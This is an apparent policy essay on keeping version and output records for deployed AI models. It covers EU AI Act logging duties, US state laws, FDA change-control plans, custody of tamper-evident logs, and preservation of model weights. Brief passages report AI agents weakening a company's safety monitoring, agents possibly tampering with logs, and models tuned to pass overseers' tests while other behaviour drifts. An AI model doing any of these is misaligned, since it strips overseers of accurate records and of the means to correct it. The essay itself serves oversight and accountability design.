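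*Article 12* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. It specifies what the logs must contain, at a minimum, only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must cover the times of each use, the database, the inputs that produced a match, and the people who checked it. The list does not include the version of the model that found the match.

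Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act. Six months is a short time in which to bring a lawsuit. If a high-risk medical system gave a patient bad advice in March and she sued in October, the provider might already have lawfully deleted the log.

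Providers must keep their technical documentation for ten years, and it must describe relevant changes over the system's life. This comes close to a version record, but the provider decides which changes are relevant. Authorities can request the documentation and the logs. The articles on logs do not require protection against later edits.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments, moved the dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. They did not move the dates for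 general-purpose models.

A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company with an older hiring tool will therefore have a reason to describe its updates as minor.

### What counts as a substantial modification

The *EU AI Act* (2024) requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

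Suppose a company declares that its tool for ranking job applicants agrees with experienced recruiters at least 90% of the time. It then lowers the model's reasoning effort to save money, and agreement falls from 92% to 85%. The change is probably a substantial modification, because the tool no longer meets its declared accuracy. If the company had declared only 80%, the same change might not count. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, the provider also carries out the assessment itself.

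Many high-risk tools will run on another company's model. If OpenAI changed the model behind the hiring tool, the company selling the tool could stop complying without knowing it. The Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the tool's provider needs, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule. The Act doesn't specifically mention notice of model changes, but the agreement would be an obvious place to require it.

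Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release by collecting and analyzing data on their performance. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027, to publish guidance on how to plan this monitoring. After a serious incident, such as a death, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation. This rule could preserve the configuration that caused the harm, unless the provider has already replaced it.

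The Omnibus also puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of most AI systems built on the provider's own model, which would include ChatGPT and Claude. Its officials can copy a company's records during an inspection. The Office can also order the company to explain its systems or keep data, but it can't recover data the company has already deleted by issuing such an order.

### General-purpose models

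Makers of general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra have had separate duties since August 2025. They must write technical documentation, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Companies that build products on these models receive part of this information, but ordinary users have no right to see it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine makers that don't comply.

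Most large developers have signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary way to show compliance. Signatories update their documentation for new versions of a model and keep the old documentation for ten years, which should give an inspector a rough version history. They are also asked on the Code's documentation form for evidence that the model is authentic, such as a hash for a downloadable model or a web address for one used online. The web address doesn't show which weights are running there.

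The Code also requires signatories to protect their documentation from "unintended alterations". This would cover a database error, but not a company that deliberately rewrites an entry.

For the most powerful models, signatories also write a report on severe risks, such as the model helping someone make biological weapons. They must update this report if a change to the model seriously undermines the report's conclusions. The change could be further training, access to new tools or more computation per answer. If the change is deliberate, they must update the report before releasing the change.

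The Code therefore covers changes made after release, but only those that affect severe risks. Anthropic's lower default effort in Claude Code would probably not have required an update, because it made the product slightly less capable.

Another EU rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a way that software can detect. It applies to every answer from an ordinary chatbot. Systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 to comply. The mark must show that AI produced the content, but it doesn't have to identify the model or its version.

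### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers developers of *frontier models*, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model" (quoted in Goodwin, 2025). The report includes details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

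New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same requirement (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make further rules (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Both laws apply to some changes after release, but neither defines "substantially modified". Large developers instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a change is big enough to disclose, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes for New York. A company could count only major retraining, in which case edits to the system prompt, routing or filters would never require a report, however much they changed the answers. New York's new office could perhaps set a stricter test.

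Another California law defines a substantial modification as an update that materially changes what a generative AI system does or how well it performs. The law requires developers to publish information about their training data when they release or substantially modify such a system. The April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering would probably have qualified. But because the law covers only training data, readers would not necessarily have learned of the change.

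Developers may remove trade secrets and security details from their SB 53 reports, but must keep the full text for five years. They don't have to publish a dated list of changes or keep any outputs. A bill that reached the New York State Senate in May would require third parties to verify that developers comply with the state's transparency rules, but it was still in committee when last listed (New York State Senate, 2026).

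### Federal testing before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell what records it involved.

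The framework covers testing before release, and its public description doesn't cover changes made afterward. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 after its release. This shows that the government has some power over deployed models, but the withdrawal didn't create any duty to record changes.

### Approving future changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar problem in medical devices, whose makers normally need a new review before they make a significant change. This works well enough for a hip implant, but less well for software that improves with frequent retraining. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes future changes, which the maker may then make without a new review as long as it follows the plan.

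In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. Suppose a program finds 92% of bone fractures on X-rays. Under the plan, its maker may retrain it on images from new scanners but must test each version on 1,000 new X-rays of fractures. The maker may release a version only if the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate lies entirely above 90%. A version that finds 920 fractures passes, with an interval of about 90.3% to 93.7%, while one that finds 910 fails because its interval starts at 89.2%.

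The maker keeps records of these tests, which FDA inspectors can examine. The FDA's rules on electronic records also call for time-stamped audit trails in which a new entry can't hide an old one, though the agency has enforced this selectively since 2003. This is more protection than the AI laws require, but the maker also keeps the audit trail, so it could still replace the whole thing.

The EU's definition of a substantial modification uses the same idea, because it excludes changes that the provider planned for in its initial assessment. A chatbot provider could also write a plan that lists the kinds of change it expects to make, such as compressing the weights or editing the system prompt, and sets tests and limits for each. For example, if Anthropic had committed to a broad set of coding evaluations with a maximum loss of 2%, the word limit in Claude Code would have failed the evaluation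 where it caused a 3% drop.

The plan would have to compare each update with the original version. If the plan instead let each update lose one percentage point compared with its predecessor, ten updates could lose ten points without breaking the plan.

A plan that covers everything a chatbot does would be much harder to write. An X-ray program has one task, and experts can usually establish the correct answer. People ask chatbots for legal advice, poems and help with a breakup, and no set of tests covers all of these. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan written that spring would probably have allowed the flattering version of GPT-4o. A plan also can't prevent accidental changes, though it could require a company to check for them regularly.

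The FDA can refuse to approve a device, but chatbots don't need approval from any US agency. Without an outside reviewer, a provider could write a plan with very loose limits.

A plan for a few high-stakes tasks, such as answering questions about drug doses and voting deadlines, seems more practical. Testers can check these answers, and mistakes can do serious harm. The provider could then change the chatbot's tone freely, but would have to retest it on these questions to make sure that a friendlier chatbot still gave the right dose.

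### Standards for AI logs

The AI Act leaves the details of logging mostly to technical standards. The most relevant is ISO/IEC 24970, which describes what events an AI system should be able to log and how to structure the information. In 2025 it was a Draft International Standard, the stage at which national standards bodies vote and comment. A company that follows a standard is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only after the EU has formally listed the standard for that purpose.

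A broader standard, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), covers how organizations manage AI. Organizations that follow it are expected to decide for themselves when their systems should keep event logs.

A common format would help an investigator compare logs from different companies, but it wouldn't stop a company from editing its own logs. Preventing that would require something like the witnessed logs of the SCITT standard.

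### Keeping answers or deleting them

Laws can require companies both to keep evidence and to delete personal data. In the *New York Times* copyright case, a judge ordered OpenAI on May 13, 2025, to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days. The order covered consumer accounts and many API customers, but not ChatGPT Enterprise customers.

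The *Times* worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around its paywall would delete the evidence. OpenAI objected that the order harmed the privacy of users who were not involved in the lawsuit, but a second judge upheld it in June. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on September 26, 2025, though it still had to keep the ones it had already saved.

In November 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. If a sample was enough to study how often ChatGPT copied articles, the court could perhaps have protected the evidence by ordering OpenAI to save a random sample from the start. Saving a sample would have been much less intrusive, but it wouldn't help a patient who needs a record of one particular answer.

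European law generally requires companies to delete personal data when they no longer need it, with exceptions for some legal duties and claims. The AI Act doesn't override this, and data protection law can change its six-month minimum for keeping logs. Companies may therefore have to work out which of a user's conversations they must keep and which they must delete.

The conflict is mainly about output records. A version record of hashes, dates and traffic shares contains no personal data, so a company could keep it for decades. For outputs, salted hashes would let the company delete a conversation while the user keeps proof of it. But an entry with an account number and an exact time may still be personal data, so leaving out the account number would be safer.

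### The burden on smaller firms

Record-keeping duties can burden small companies proportionally more. If the paperwork takes one full-time employee, that is a tenth of the staff at a ten-person startup but a negligible share at Google.

EU lawmakers have partly accepted this objection. They acknowledge in the preamble to the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act has been more burdensome than expected. Smaller companies will be able to use a simplified form for their technical documentation, and some can also meet parts of the quality-management rules in a simpler way.

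The American laws exempt most small companies, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. New York's law also exempts companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

These exemptions also apply to many of the companies that host other developers' models, where Chauvin and colleagues found most of the suspected changes. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature also recognizes that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

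A basic version record would also need little storage. If a company made ten changes a day and each entry took up one kilobyte, a year's records would fill less than four megabytes. Collecting accurate entries would cost more than storing them, but it should be easier for a small company with a few servers than for Anthropic, with thousands of servers and several kinds of chip. Risk assessments, quality-management systems and legal advice, which a law could require separately, are likely to cost more than the records.

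Small companies are often customers of larger ones too. A startup that builds a tutoring app on Claude can't hash Anthropic's weights, but it can record its own system prompt and the model name it requested. If each company had to record only the parts it controls, the startup would have little to do, and Anthropic's records could help the startup find out why its tutor's explanations suddenly got worse.

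## What could an oversight body verify with such records?

An oversight body could currently verify very little from outside. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to check that the model answering requests is the one described in the safety report. If a company kept good records of versions and outputs, a regulator could use them to answer five questions, though each answer would leave some uncertainty.

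| Question | Record needed | What makes it trustworthy | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the tested configuration the one released? | The same hashes in the test report and the version record | Attestation from both the test servers and the customers' servers | Whether the tests would have caught the problem |
| When did it change? | Version records with start, end and arrival times | A public log with independent witnesses | Changes that nobody logged |
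| Who approved the change? | An approval signed by a named person, with the test results | Personal signing keys, and servers that reject unapproved files | Whether that person understood the change |
| Which configuration produced this output? | An output record | A signature from the attested server, or a cryptographic proof | What other software did to the request before it arrived |
| Was everyone served the same one? | Output records for all requests, and measured traffic shares | Inspectors who pick the records at random | Differences that affect very few people |

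### From the safety report to the product

Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies whose safety report names a fixed model that customers can also call. According to its system card for Opus 4.7, it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, although some scores for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal versions. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 lists scores for "gpt-5-thinking", but API customers use names like gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which dated snapshot the scores belong to. Publishing a hash of the tested model next to each score would remove the ambiguity.

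Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, already does part of this. It identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, which Abraham and Bucknall treat as proof that such a link is practical. Customers still have to trust that Replicate's servers loaded the files that match the hash, so a regulator would also want attestation.

Hashes would matter more if outsiders tested models during training. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* that OpenAI had named no partner and set no terms of access. Training keeps changing the weights, so a test done halfway through describes a model that customers will probably never use. Hashes would at least show which results belong to the final version.

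Results for the final version also go out of date. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) considers organizations that rely on a fairness audit of a model someone else hosts. When the provider replaces the model, neither the organization nor the regulator can see that the audit no longer applies. An employer might then defend its hiring decisions with evidence about a model no longer in use. A version record would show when the audit stopped applying.

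The audit's conclusion may still be right after that date, because the new model can have the same bias as the old one. The paper therefore suggests auditing a whole class of models, or holding the provider accountable instead of the organization that uses the model. Auditing a class makes sense for a bias that appears in one model after another, but it would be a poor way to catch something like the flattering version of GPT-4o, which differed from the version before it.

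### Approvals, single answers and equal treatment

A manager's signature on an update doesn't show whether the manager had a good reason to approve it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) proposes also keeping the evidence behind the decision. The record includes the tolerance, the final measured ranges and the point at which testing stopped, so a third party can recompute the verdict. For example, a company that accepts a loss of up to two percentage points could approve an update if its tests put the loss between 0 and 1.5 points, but not if they put it between 1 and 3.

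The method also limits the total risk of a wrong approval over a series of updates. Without that limit, a company that accepted a 5% risk each time and tested 20 bad updates would have about a 64% chance of approving at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). However, the third party relies on results that the company logged, so its verdict would be wrong if those results were false.

After the Claude Code problems of spring 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to that product's system prompt, and said it had built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. These internal controls would be more useful to a regulator if Anthropic logged the evaluation results with each change.

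For single outputs, a public agency could offer stronger evidence than most chatbot companies. In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), a TEE produces a signed bundle for each evaluation of a grant application, and the bundle goes into a tamper-evident log. A rejected applicant who has the bundle, the list of approved files and the chip maker's certificates can check that:

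- the hardware's signature is genuine
- the TEE loaded the approved model, scoring rules and prompt
- nobody edited the evaluation afterward
- the evaluated file is the one the applicant submitted
- the timestamp is earlier than the complaint

This is easier for an agency than for OpenAI, because the agency can use one model and one prompt for every applicant.

An oversight body would find it harder to establish whether everyone gets the same configuration. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclose which dated snapshot the chatbot uses. A model can also remain available longer on one platform than on another. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon Bedrock listed it until September 10.

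An inspector could pick output records at random and look for unexpected configurations. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong servers, as in the early weeks of Anthropic's 2025 routing bug, checking 373 records would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. For the same chance of finding a problem that affected 0.03% of requests, the inspector would need to check about 10,000 records. The inspector has to choose from the complete list of records, and a published Merkle root would make any later change to that list detectable.

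### What the records would have shown in known cases

The table assumes that the companies had logged every change automatically and issued a receipt with every answer.

| Case | What the records would have shown | When | What they would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's lower default effort | The default going from high to medium | March 4, 2026 | How much users would mind |
| Claude Code's caching bug | A new release of the software | March 26, 2026 | That the release kept deleting reasoning |
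| GPT-5.6 Sol experiment | A second configuration and its share of traffic | The start of the experiment | Whether the answers got worse |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | A new prompt without a proper approval | Almost at once | Why the employee did it |
| Grok, July 2025 | The return of old instructions | Late on July 7 | What Grok would write because of them |
| Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard | Which answers the software had weakened | With each answer | Whether the restriction was justified |

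In the case of the lower default effort, a log would have added little to the dialog that Anthropic showed in the product. Receipts would have been more useful because they could have included the effort setting, which Claude Code sends to the API with each request. A programmer who had chosen high effort could then have ruled out the lower default as the cause of bad answers.

The caching bug is the clearest example of a problem that a log would not have revealed. A log would have dated the release that contained the bug, but the entry would have described the harmless change Anthropic's engineers intended. The release would also have been one of many. Anthropic fixed the bug in version 2.1.101 on April 10 and had removed all three problems by version 2.1.116 on April 20, so the version number rose by 15 in ten days.

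Detailed receipts might have exposed the bug. After a long break, each request included an instruction for the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning, although this instruction should have been sent only once. Receipts that listed it would have shown the repetition from the first day, but somebody would have had to think of comparing them with the description of the change.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the usefulness of a log would have depended largely on who could read it. If the log had stored the reasoning settings in a salted hash, the public would have learned that some share of traffic had different settings, but not that the hidden number had fallen. An inspector who could see the settings would have learned both. Users found the number themselves, so they already knew more about the change than they could have learned from a public log of hashes, though the log would have shown them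 how many people were in the experiment.

In the Grok case of July 2025, salted hashes would also have hidden from the public that the "new" prompt matched an old one. Anyone could have seen the match with plain hashes, because identical prompts have the same fingerprint. With a fresh salt each time, only xAI or an inspector who had the text could have noticed it. A log alone would not have stopped the change, whichever kind of hash it used. Stopping it would have required servers that rejected any prompt without a valid approval.

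The Fable safeguard was different because Anthropic wanted to hide it from the people it affected. An accurate receipt that users could read would have revealed the safeguard the first time it weakened an answer. A compromise would be to put a salted hash of any interventions in every receipt, including receipts for normal answers, and give only a regulator the means to read it, but users would still not have known when their answers were weakened.

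### Who should hold the log?

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) calls server-side logs "self-certifying" because the organization that produces such a log also controls the system that could modify it. If a patient sues a company over its chatbot's advice, the company holds the main evidence, and the court has no good way to tell whether the company has altered it.

Who holds the log matters even if the company's managers are honest, because an employee could also change it. The employee who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025 bypassed xAI's review process and might have been able to bypass an internal log too. AI agents could also tamper with a log. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had weakened its safety monitoring. Neither an employee nor an agent could easily alter a copy that someone outside the company already held.

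| Design | Who can read the details | Whom outsiders have to trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public log of hashes | Only the company, until it reveals them | The company, to enter true hashes | People see that something changed, but not what |
| Confidential log held by a regulator or auditor | The regulator or auditor | The holder, to notice problems and report them | The public can't check the holder's work |
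| Company's own log with sampled inspection | The company, and inspectors for the entries they pick | The company, not to rewrite entries between visits | Rare false entries usually escape |

The main argument for a public log is that more people can check it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) draws on experience with the signing service Sigstore to argue that signatures become useful in practice only when people know who signed, which keys to trust, and where to find a public record they can monitor. The paper describes its own system, which stores receipts for decisions about AI requests, as only a local evidence mechanism.

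A confidential log suits companies that don't want competitors to read their prompts. In Camargo's proposal, which comes closest to this design, a company would sign every change to its rules for steering and filtering outputs and record it in a tamper-evident log. Authorized auditors would check whether the running configuration matches the company's declared policy. He reasons that the company could commit to hashes without publishing the rules, while auditors could still establish whether anything had changed between evaluation and production.

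The holder of a confidential log would need enough staff to read it, and would have to protect it from theft.

A company that keeps its own log can make it very detailed. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that uses a program to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. An auditor reviewing a six-month-old case can reconstruct which version was running, which clinical rules were active and which thresholds set off the alert. This works well when the hospital controls the model, but if it rented one from an AI company, its log might contain little more than the model's name.

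Inspecting a random sample of entries in such a log is better at finding common problems than rare ones. Suppose a company makes ten changes a day, or 3,650 a year, and falsifies five of the entries. An inspector who thoroughly checks 100 random entries has about a 13% chance of finding a false one. To have a 95% chance, the inspector would have to check about 1,650.

Combining the designs seems better than using any of the three alone. The company could keep the full entries, publish the log's root every day, and let inspectors demand any entry later. The root would stop the company from rewriting an entry after learning which ones the inspectors had chosen, and the contents would stay private. Inspectors would still have to compare entries with evidence from the servers, because an entry can be false when it is first written.

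### Deciding whether a change did harm

No record shows whether a change was harmful. As Camargo points out, attestation can establish that a particular policy ran, but people still have to judge whether the policy was fair, justified or legal. They also need to know how the change affected the model's answers, which usually means running the old and new versions side by side.

Suppose an auditor gives the old and new versions the same 1,000 questions about drug doses. Most of the answers are equally good, but 30 are worse in the new version and 10 are better. If the change had made no difference overall, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.2% of the time. Experts would only need to examine the answers that differ. If the company has deleted the old version, the auditor can measure how often the new one makes mistakes, but can't tell whether it makes more than the old one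 did.

The log can help an overseer decide which changes to test. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A large change in what the model can do or what it refuses would require a full re-evaluation.
- A measurable drift in its answers to fixed prompts would require an update to the documentation.
- A change to a component, such as the system prompt or a filter, would require a logged notice within a set time.

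Claude Code's word limit would have required a logged notice but might not have led to a re-evaluation, because Anthropic's tests before the release found no harm. Abraham and Bucknall also warn that a company could tune its model to the overseer's tests while other behavior drifts. They suggest rotating the tests or keeping some secret, though they don't expect this to solve the problem completely.

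### Keeping old versions for auditors

Many old versions are no longer available. In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) studied 74,029 papers on language technology. About 20,600 of them used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and by June 2026 a third of these relied on at least one model that the company had shut down. For 1,348 papers, the companies had shut down every closed model used. Only 14% of the mentions of closed models specified an exact snapshot, so even if the companies brought the old models back, readers often wouldn't know which snapshot to use.

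Some evidence lasts much longer than the model it describes. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, note that the EU's AI Act sets separate periods for keeping documents and logs, and that providers retire commercial models on a separate schedule. A regulator could have ten years of documentation about a high-risk system that nobody can run anymore.

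In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each model it retires and keep the report with the weights. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" but wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models.

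Storing a model is cheap, since one with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. The larger expense is keeping old models available to the public, because that cost rises roughly in line with the number of models, as Häggström notes in *On model weight preservation*. Auditors don't need continuous availability, so a company could load an old model for a few days when an investigation required it.

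But the promise to store weights doesn't by itself give auditors a right to run them. The promise also lasts only as long as the company, and people may want to sue a company that has just failed. An outside custodian could hold an encrypted copy, but that would add another place from which someone could steal the weights.

An auditor would often need more than a model's weights to reproduce its past behavior. The caching bug that affected Opus 4.6 in the spring of 2026 was not in the weights, so an auditor who had only those could not reproduce it. The company would also have to keep the prompts, filters, settings and software, and possibly some of the old chips. It could limit this work by including a separate hash for each part in every version record. It could then reassemble old configurations from the records while storing each part only once, since thousands of records might refer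 to the same few sets of weights.

A preserved copy can closely reproduce its old answers, though not always exactly. When Ku and Siddiqui ran models three times on the same cases at temperature zero, the decision varied in only 2 of 100 model-case combinations, but the wording of the reasons varied more often. The auditor could confirm the copy was genuine by checking its hashes against the log.
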